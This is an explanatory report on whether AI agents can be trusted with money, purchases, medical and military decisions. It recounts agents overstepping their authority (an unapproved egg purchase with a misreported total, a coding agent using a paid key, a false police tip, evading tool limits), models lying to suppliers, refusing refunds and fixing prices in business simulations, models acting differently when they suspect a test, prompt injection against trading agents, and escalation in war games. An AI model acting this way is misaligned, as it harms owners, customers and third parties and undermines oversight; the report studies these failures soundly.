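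Optimists also argue that the contests gave the models poor tools. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a top hedge fund, with private research and faster trading. StockBench provides some support for this. An earlier Kimi model's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news, and to 0.6% without news or company figures, though differences that small could be noise. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund driven by language models, gives models company filings, analysts' forecasts and a few web searches, then asks them which way earnings estimates will move. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in late 2025. That skill is useful for an analyst, but share prices may already reflect what the model has worked out. Someone else must also decide how much to bet on each forecast, which Azhang thinks current models are bad at.

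Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says no AI trading bot he follows has yet shown a lasting advantage. He expects anyone who finds one to keep quiet, since others would copy a published strategy until it stopped being profitable. Public contests could therefore make AI look worse at investing than it is. But this possibility isn't evidence that successful strategies are being hidden, and households couldn't rely on a strategy that a hedge fund kept secret.

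### Losing to the market and losing control of risk

Trust in an investment agent depends more on whether it risks only what the owner can afford to lose than on whether it beats the market. An agent that can't beat the market may not be worth paying for, but it could still be safe to trust. A household that wants the market's return can tell the agent to buy an index fund and hold it.

Short trials measure the size of an agent's bets much better than its skill. Luck may decide whether an account is up or down after 17 days, but the size of its swings shows how much was bet. The fund in the earlier example, whose returns have a standard deviation of 16 points a year, would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points over 17 days. GPT-5's 63% loss is 18 times that. Bad luck could explain why GPT-5 was wrong about the direction of prices, but a loss that large was possible only because its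 bets were large.

The benchmarks give conflicting results on whether agents take too much risk when they can't borrow heavily. A standard measure of risk is drawdown, the largest fall in a portfolio's value from a peak. In StockBench, every model had a smaller drawdown than a buy-and-hold strategy. In AI-Trader, every model had a larger drawdown than the index in both stock markets. In the American trial, GPT-5 earned slightly less than the index fund and had a drawdown of 10.6%, compared with the fund's 3.9%.

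Alpha Arena's instructions probably encouraged some of the recklessness. Nof1 told the models to maximise profit and offered them up to 20 times leverage, at which a 5% move against a bet wipes out the money behind it. An agent told to protect a family's savings might behave more like GPT-5.4 in the Hong Kong trial. But the owner would still need it to interpret that instruction consistently, and Nof1 found that seemingly trivial changes to the wording of its instructions had large effects on the models' trading.

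A broker can enforce some caution from outside the model by banning borrowed money and capping the number of trades. Conventional trading algorithms already work without approval inside such limits. But each limit blocks only one way of losing money. The hedge-fund design in Agent Market Arena lost its 29% on Tesla without borrowing to enlarge its bets. It lost the money largely by betting that the price would fall, so the broker would have to ban those bets too. An agent bound by enough of these rules no longer has open-ended control.

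A cautious owner would learn more from a trial that gives agents a maximum loss and counts how often they exceed it than from a contest that ranks them by profit. The trial would cover many accounts and many wordings of the same instruction. A few months of testing could expose an agent that regularly ignores its limit, but could easily miss one that fails only in a crash, when another trader deliberately misleads it, or after a faulty software update like the one that nearly destroyed the broker Knight Capital in 2012.

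## Do AI agents stay within what their owners authorised?

AI agents have bought goods, given away money and used other people's computer systems without permission, sometimes while doing the rest of their job well. An agent may make a mistake, such as sending the wrong amount. It may understand its goal but pursue it in a way the owner would not have approved, for example by lying to a supplier. Or an outsider may trick it. Owners need different safeguards for each problem. Checking the balance before a payment can catch a wrong amount but won't stop a lie, and an honest, careful agent can still fall for a trick.

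### A $31 order of eggs

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own web browser. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged it in to grocery services where he had saved his credit cards. Fowler recalls in his column that he had walked away from the computer when he got a phone alert about a purchase. Operator had bought eggs for $13.19, although it had already seen some for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Delivery, fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

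Fowler had asked only for a price, so his request did not require buying the eggs. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase. The company told him that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies that his order was not the only case. OpenAI also promised stricter confirmation rules and better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask. The safeguard therefore seems to have depended partly on the model recognising when it applied, much like Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw. A payment system that requires the customer's fingerprint does not depend on the model in this way.

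### A six-figure gift to a stranger

In February 2026, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in it and an account on the social network X. He told it to do whatever it wanted. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged for money.

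In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traces the error to a software crash that forced him to start a new session. He told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up its old habits but did not learn that it already owned about 52 million tokens. When someone asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens and then checked its balance. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent everything.

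Some observers blamed a misplaced decimal point instead, according to COIN360. Pash's explanation fits the blockchain record better, because the agent sent its full balance and a decimal error would have matched that amount only by coincidence. The begging story, which may have been false, doesn't explain the size of the gift either, because the stranger had asked for only $320.

Reports of the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives about $442,000, which is the number of tokens multiplied by a market price of just under one cent. Pash rounds this up to $450,000. The lowest figure comes from the agent's own post on X, which said "a quarter million dollars" without showing a calculation. The token's price was moving fast, so the agent may have used a different price. All of these are paper values, because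 selling 5% of a new token's supply would push the price down. Whale Alert reports that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.

Pash had allowed gifts, so only the amount was wrong. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that the agent's instructions included "make no mistakes". That instruction does little to prevent mistakes the agent fails to detect. A wallet that refused transfers above $1,000 would have stopped the payment.

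### A coding agent that found another way to pay

dev112 (2026), in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an agent that ran up a bill of about $453 in one day. The developer had divided a large job of analysing images and videos among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All ten ran on a flat-rate subscription, with instructions to keep going until their work was complete. One session wrote programs that sent the work to OpenAI's interface for developers, which charges by use. The key it needed was in a settings file in the folder where it was working.

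The billing record shows 1,917 paid requests on 19 July 2026. The month's bill was $812, above the $600 spending limit the developer had set. The agent's log did not list the paid requests, because the separate programs had made them, so the developer found out about them only from the billing page.

Nobody had approved this spending. The agent was competently finishing the job it had been given, though from the outside the spending looks like a billing error. The developer's instructions banned one other route, the ChatGPT website, but did not mention the paid interface. According to the post, the agent switched to paid requests because its subscription allowance had run out, but that order of events is uncertain because in the log lines it cites, the paid programs appear near the beginning and the notice about the allowance appears at the end.

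The story is one customer's account, but billing records support it, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed that the company charges for such requests separately from the subscription. Another forum user pointed out that such persistence is often useful. If one way of connecting to a website fails, most programmers want the agent to try another. The agent would have needed to recognise that this alternative cost money and ask first.

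### A simulated year in the vending business

Andon Labs, the startup behind the shop and café, also runs a simulation that shows how agents pursue a goal when nobody approves their methods. The original version, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), mainly tested whether a model could keep a simple business going. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini turned a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went off course after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck on something irrelevant. These breakdowns did not tend to begin when the model's context filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause.

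In Andon Labs' harder *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. The run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Sales vary with the weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent is told that its main goal is profit and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

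Scores have risen quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,000 and GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September 2026, with $15,500. Andon Labs fitted a straight line to the record-setting models and found a rise of $822 a month. Andon Labs also estimates, according to Epoch AI, that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times the record. At $822 a month, the best model would take almost five more years to reach that level.

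The newest model isn't always the best. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, partly because it accepted prices about twice as high and often left its vending machine mostly empty. It did better when the researchers told it to reason less. They suspect that long reasoning filled its context, so it had to summarise its history more often and lost details.

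### Lies, unpaid refunds and cartels

Andon Labs also reads what the models write to suppliers, customers and rivals. The rivals are other agents in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. The table shows average balances from the single-player test and behaviour from both versions. Most of this information comes from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

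| Model | Average final balance | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
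| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had paid by about a fifth and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. In another, from a different run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The second supplier matched the $1.00 price.

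Inc. quotes Andon Labs as saying that Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds. Claude World reports that the model listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies in its review of the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six Arena games.

Competing businesses that agree on prices are usually breaking the law, and the models sometimes noted this before fixing prices. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, then wrote approvingly that its "pricing coordination worked". Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against it, but later proposed similar deals anyway. It also broke 11 truces with its rivals and, according to TechFeed, waited a week before telling one competitor, Kimi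 K3, that it had dropped their agreement.

In the five Arena games reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted invitations to join one, and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games are few, the company looked at a larger set of runs in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. That sample is still small, and if the two models were equally prone to price-fixing, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its emails were about coordinating prices.

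Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm. If so, an owner who checked only for obvious fraud would think the model more trustworthy than it is.

Behaviour also changes from one version to the next. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, but Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. By contrast, GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. Each new model therefore needs to be tested again for honesty as well as accuracy.

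### How much does a simulation prove?

Andon Labs' instructions practically encourage this behaviour, because they make the final bank balance the only measure of success and don't require the agent to be honest or obey the law. If a person told to win a board game bluffed, we wouldn't conclude that they would defraud a real supplier. Under the literal wording of the prompt, the agents may not have exceeded their authority.

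But the instructions can't fully explain the misconduct, because GPT-6 Astra had the same ones, never lied and made the most money. That result is also encouraging, because it shows that a model can do well at this business without cheating. Real owners may not write much better instructions. The company imagined at the start, which hands over its bank account and asks for a profit, has said nothing about refunds or cartels, because a human manager would know that both the owner and the law set limits. Andon Labs could test how much of the misconduct came from the prompt by running the same models with one more sentence requiring honest and lawful dealing.

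The models often know, or suspect, that the business isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Opus 4.8 decided that the simulation allowed price coordination. When it turned down unethical actions, it usually gave fear of a penalty as the reason. The models' behaviour here may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat real customers. Anthropic's own tests are further evidence of this. TechFeed reports that the company had found less deception in Opus 5 than in its other recent models, five days before Andon Labs published its results.

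Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a test from the real world. Some evidence supports him. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If a model behaves well only when it believes that its actions are real, its owner also depends on it judging correctly whether they are.

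Too much suspicion also causes trouble. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account of Claude Fable 5.2, which recognised the vending-machine benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers, but it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and came 12th. In a real shop, an agent that treated complaints this way might ignore people who were owed money.

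### Unapproved actions on real websites

Agents have also taken routes nobody approved outside any simulation. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four types of case:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
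- It used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the break-ins.

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when the model sent Philadelphia police an entirely false tip about an unsolved murder through an online form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not prohibited submitting forms in general.

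A person would probably have understood that a false murder tip was destructive, or at least unacceptable. Like the developer with the $453 bill, Anthropic had listed forbidden actions, but the list left out the harmful one or described it too loosely. Owners who give an agent open-ended control will always have this problem, because they can't list every harmful method in advance.

The tip did little damage because the notification went to a spam folder. The delay in finding it was more worrying. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic specialises in AI safety and still missed the tip for ten weeks, and most businesses have fewer people to read their logs. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic then cut off live internet access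 for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

Anthropic has also built an automatic check for its tests, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, looks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a search of the logs, this check works before the damage is done, but it covers only the behaviours it was built to recognise and might miss, for example, an agent filling in a police form.

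### When an outsider steers the agent

Prompt injection is text planted in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent takes it for an instruction. It can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the pages it reads as text in the same context, and has no completely reliable way to tell which parts it should obey. An agent that finds a note inside an invoice saying "pay this account instead" may follow it without checking who wrote it.

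Outsiders can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. The reporters who got free goods from the newsroom vending machine used invented rules and documents. In Vending-Bench 2, Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". A filter for hidden commands would not catch such lies, because the messages look like ordinary business.

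In finance, anyone who can influence an agent may be able to profit from its trades. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. None combined a check on a news item's source with a check for confirmation elsewhere. None of the seven projects that had published their code enforced a maximum loss or a maximum position outside the model.

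The two researchers then tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held shares in a company and sold them all after reading a fake headline. The models also sold everything after reading the hoax press release that briefly wiped $2.2 billion off the value of the technology company Emulex in 2000. Human investors fell for that hoax too, so the models did no worse than many people, but people read the news at different times and disagree about it. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decision as the models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run, because all the sell orders arrived almost at once.

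The trading pause that American exchanges use for shares in large companies did not start in any of 300 such runs. Automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the model prevented the crashes. The simulation probably overstates the danger, since real traders use a wider mix of models, news sources and strategies, and many would buy when a price fell for no good reason.

The review is better evidence about research designs than about products. None of the published code could place a real order, so a company would have to add that part and might add limits too. Robinhood, for example, keeps each agent's money in a separate account. The ratings also involved a lot of judgement. When Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same designs, it disagreed with them on 53% of the individual ratings. They take this to mean that the work still needs human experts, but it may also mean that the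 criteria are hard to apply. The code's lack of loss limits is easier to verify than the ratings.

Wang and Saxena cite tests of prompt injection in which planted instructions still succeeded against GPT-5-class, Claude 4.x and Gemini 3.x models. They also calculate that if ten agents read the same channel, one compromised agent could start a chain of infections, even if all of them used the frontier model that did best in one of those tests. In the simplest model of contagion, a chain keeps growing only if each infected agent infects more than one other on average, so with ten readers, more than about one planted instruction in ten would have to work. These results don't cover GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4, which may do better.

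Even a high score would need careful reading, because attackers can try again. An agent that resists 99% of independent attempts will probably fail at least once in 100, just as small chances of error add up over the steps of a long job. Attackers also learn which approaches work, so they may need fewer attempts than this suggests. By contrast, nobody is searching for the conditions that cause the agent's ordinary mistakes.

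### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

These cases show that agents sometimes overstep, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of times the agent could have failed, and incident collections usually have only an incomplete count of failures. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records Lobstar Wilde's gift of $441,000 in tokens, but there are no similar entries for agents that sent the right amount.

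Collections of incidents also miss failures that nobody notices or reports. Lobstar Wilde made its mistake on a public blockchain and joked about it to thousands of followers, but a company whose agent pays the same bill twice may never find out, and if it does, it has little reason to tell anyone. The number of reported incidents can rise simply because more people use agents.

In Anthropic's published totals, the rate of break-ins by Claude depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in all, or one in 120 million. The rate was lower because most of the added transcripts came from work in which a break-in was much less likely or impossible.

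A deliberately demanding test produced a far higher figure. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual security safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). That is alarming for anyone running such tests, but a household can't use it to estimate how often a shopping agent would act without permission.

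Rates from everyday use would be more helpful if they count something owners care about. In *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne summarises Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may need hundreds for one task. If a task took 200 completions and each had a 0.01% chance of a violation, about one task in 50 would contain one. The true rate could be lower, because 0.01% is an upper bound, or higher, because the monitor may have missed some violations.

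Companies that run agents for customers could produce better figures by checking a random sample of actions, including those that nobody complained about. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did. If they checked 3,000 randomly chosen trades and found no unauthorised ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 trades were unauthorised.

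## How well do AI systems make medical and military decisions?

AI systems now diagnose simulated patients better than general physicians do, and radiologists in a large Swedish trial found more breast cancers with AI's help. These results are some of the best evidence against the view that AI is too unreliable for critical decisions. Military decisions are much harder to test. In simulated crises, language models have often escalated, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons.

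### How Microsoft tested an AI on difficult cases

Microsoft built the diagnostic system MAI-DxO around existing language models and published its latest results in the journal *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

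Many earlier tests gave the AI a full summary of the case and a list of answers to choose from. In KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, says, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft's test instead starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The AI or physician can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for an earlier version of the test.

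A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the published case doesn't include a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test doesn't help with the diagnosis. A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because the patient would then receive largely the same care as with the exact diagnosis.

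MAI-DxO has one model play five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diseases, the second picks the tests that would best distinguish them, and the third argues against the leading theory. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

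Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model, at least in the 2025 version. By itself, o3 scored 78.6% at an average cost of $7,850 per case. The five-role scaffold raised its score to 81.9% and cut the average cost to $4,735. Weaker models gained more from the scaffold.

### What the simulated cases leave out

The physicians worked under unusual conditions. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 general practitioners and hospital generalists and barred them from looking anything up, because the answers were online. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case and averaged 20%, and the best of them scored 41%. In the newer comparison, physicians could use references but still scored less than half as well as MAI-DxO. But a generalist with a baffling patient would normally call in a specialist, and Microsoft didn't test teams of specialists. The results therefore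 show that the AI beats a generalist working alone, which matters most where no specialist is available.

The 304 hard cases also include no healthy patients. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't measure how often the system would diagnose a disease that isn't there. In ordinary practice, that rate could matter more than accuracy on rare diseases. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 people who visit a clinic with tiredness have a serious illness, and an AI identifies all 10 but also wrongly diagnoses 5% of the others. It would give about 50 people a false diagnosis, five for each correct one, and some of them would have biopsies or take drugs they didn't need.

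The gatekeeper is also easier to deal with than a patient. It answers in clinical language, while patients may forget their medication or lie about how much they drink. Test results arrive at once, whereas a doctor treating a suspected infection may have to start antibiotics before the results come back. Each case ends with the diagnosis, so the scores don't measure whether the AI would have chosen a good treatment.

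Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on past cases from the hospital's emergency department. They graded its diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. The patients had already been treated, so a wrong answer couldn't hurt anyone, but their records were messier than the teaching cases in journals.

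In a study led by Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School, language models were highly accurate at naming the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026). Doctors rely on that list early on, when they know little and have to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out first. An AI that usually gets the final diagnosis right could therefore still send a patient home too soon.

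Microsoft's next study should be more informative. The company plans to have patients at Beth Israel talk to MAI-DxO directly, and to compare the system's assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. The study would include healthy and mildly ill patients, but it would still measure agreement with doctors more than whether patients' health improved.

### AI in breast cancer screening

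The Swedish mammography trial MASAI has a much stronger design because it randomly assigned real women to screening with or without AI and then followed what happened to them. It included 105,915 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also see the AI's assessment as they read. A person still read every scan, and the AI mainly decided which ones needed a second reader.

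The full results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026 as Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, with these main figures:

| Measure | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
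| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do, and they found more cancers without recalling more healthy women.

The evidence that AI support reduced the number of missed cancers is weaker. Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are often ones that the last screening missed. The rates in the table work out to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. That is 12% fewer, but chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cases. The trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse on this measure, and it succeeded.

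Sensitivity can also rise without any benefit to patients. If radiologists find more slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, the share of cancers found at screening goes up even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Combining the AI group's 6.4 cancers found at screening with the other group's 1.76 interval cancers still gives a sensitivity of 78%, so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening. But most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes as a sign of real benefit. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* adds that women in the AI group were less likely to develop aggressive or advanced cancers in the following two years.

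The evidence is mixed on whether the AI could have read the scans by itself. In a separate study of past screenings, the version of the software that MASAI used gave its highest score, 10, to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found. In MASAI, finding the other 13% would have depended on a single radiologist, and a clinic that let the AI clear every scan scoring below 10 would have missed them. A newer version gave the highest score to 93.5%. However, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. It may therefore be possible to automate this task fully, perhaps with a lower threshold for calling in a person.

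Even then, the AI's authority would be narrow. It scores one type of image and can't order an operation or change the screening programme. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also separates tasks like this from open-ended diagnosis, and finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy.

### How Utah lets an AI prescribe

Utah has gone further by letting AI systems prescribe a limited range of drugs. The state first allowed one company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Renewals are a fairly cautious place to start, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. In October 2026, a second pilot began in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial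 prescriptions*, describes how the supervision loosens in stages:

- For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve every prescription before it takes effect.
- Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm from any one mistake. A patient who gets the wrong cream may have a rash or a few more weeks of acne, and can stop using the cream. An AI that could choose any drug might prescribe one that is dangerous in pregnancy or interacts badly with another medicine.

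The stages address part of the sceptics' case because the AI has to build up a record with real patients before it gets more freedom. They also deal with changing conditions better than a single test before launch would, because the weekly checks may reveal if a software update or a new group of patients makes the AI perform worse.

These samples are small, though. By the same 3/*p* rule as for the payments agent, 100 prescriptions without a serious error would show with 95% confidence only that the serious error rate is below about 3%. After 500, the limit would be about 0.6%. That limit may be good enough for acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that could kill someone. To use the same stages for riskier drugs, a state would need many more patients in each.

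Weekly samples are also better at finding common errors than rare ones. Suppose a physician checks 50 prescriptions a week. If the AI starts getting 2% of them wrong, the physician has a 64% chance of sampling at least one mistake in the first week and an 87% chance within two weeks. If it gets one in 5,000 wrong, the physician would take about two years on average to sample one. The checks also depend on the physician recognising an error, and people who review a machine's work tend to defer to it.

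Two months is too short to judge the acne pilot by its results. The most useful results would be how often physicians overruled the AI in the first 100 cases and how many patients later needed a different treatment. It would be encouraging if physicians rarely overruled the AI, but the second figure would be better evidence because it doesn't depend on the reviewing physician's judgement.

### Language models in simulated wars

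Researchers have tested language models as military commanders in simulated crises, because no army can randomly assign real crises to human and AI commanders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes one of the first large experiments of this kind. In each game, a single model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, the countries could exchange messages and choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis.

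All five models tested escalated at least sometimes, even in games that began peacefully, and often in ways that were hard to predict. Countries tended to build up weapons in response to each other. Nuclear strikes were rare. The least predictable model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely, and its stated reason for one nuclear decision was "We have it! Let's use it." Companies have since replaced all of these models, and a military probably wouldn't have used that version of GPT-4.

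In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in a confrontation with another. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted what the opponent would do, announced their intentions and then chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and the models often used this to deceive each other.

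At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever gave in or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. At most, they reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but became far more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so testing it only in the open-ended games would have made it seem much safer than it was.

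Nuclear strikes went from rare to nearly universal in two years, but the two experiments had such different rules that the rise may not mean newer models are more willing to use nuclear weapons. Payne put the models straight into a nuclear standoff between two rivals, while the countries in the earlier games had many other things to do. Twenty-one games between three models also can't show how often AI would escalate in general. To compare the generations fairly, researchers would need to run old and new models through the same games.

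### Would models behave this way in a real crisis?

The main criticism of these experiments is that behaviour in a game may not carry over to real decisions. A model's choices in a game have no real consequences, and it may have identified the situation as fictional, as some models did in the simulated vending business. Its training text may also make it more likely to escalate, because novels and histories cover crises that got out of hand far more than those that ended quietly. People are often reckless in war games too, and neither experiment compared the models with human players in the same games.

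The results are still worth taking seriously because a military that used a language model as an adviser would probably describe the crisis to it in text and ask for options, much as the researchers did. An officer would want to know if mentioning a deadline changes the model's advice, whether or not the model treated the crisis as real. Researchers could learn more by giving the same scenarios to experienced officers and to models, and by varying whether the description sounds like a game.

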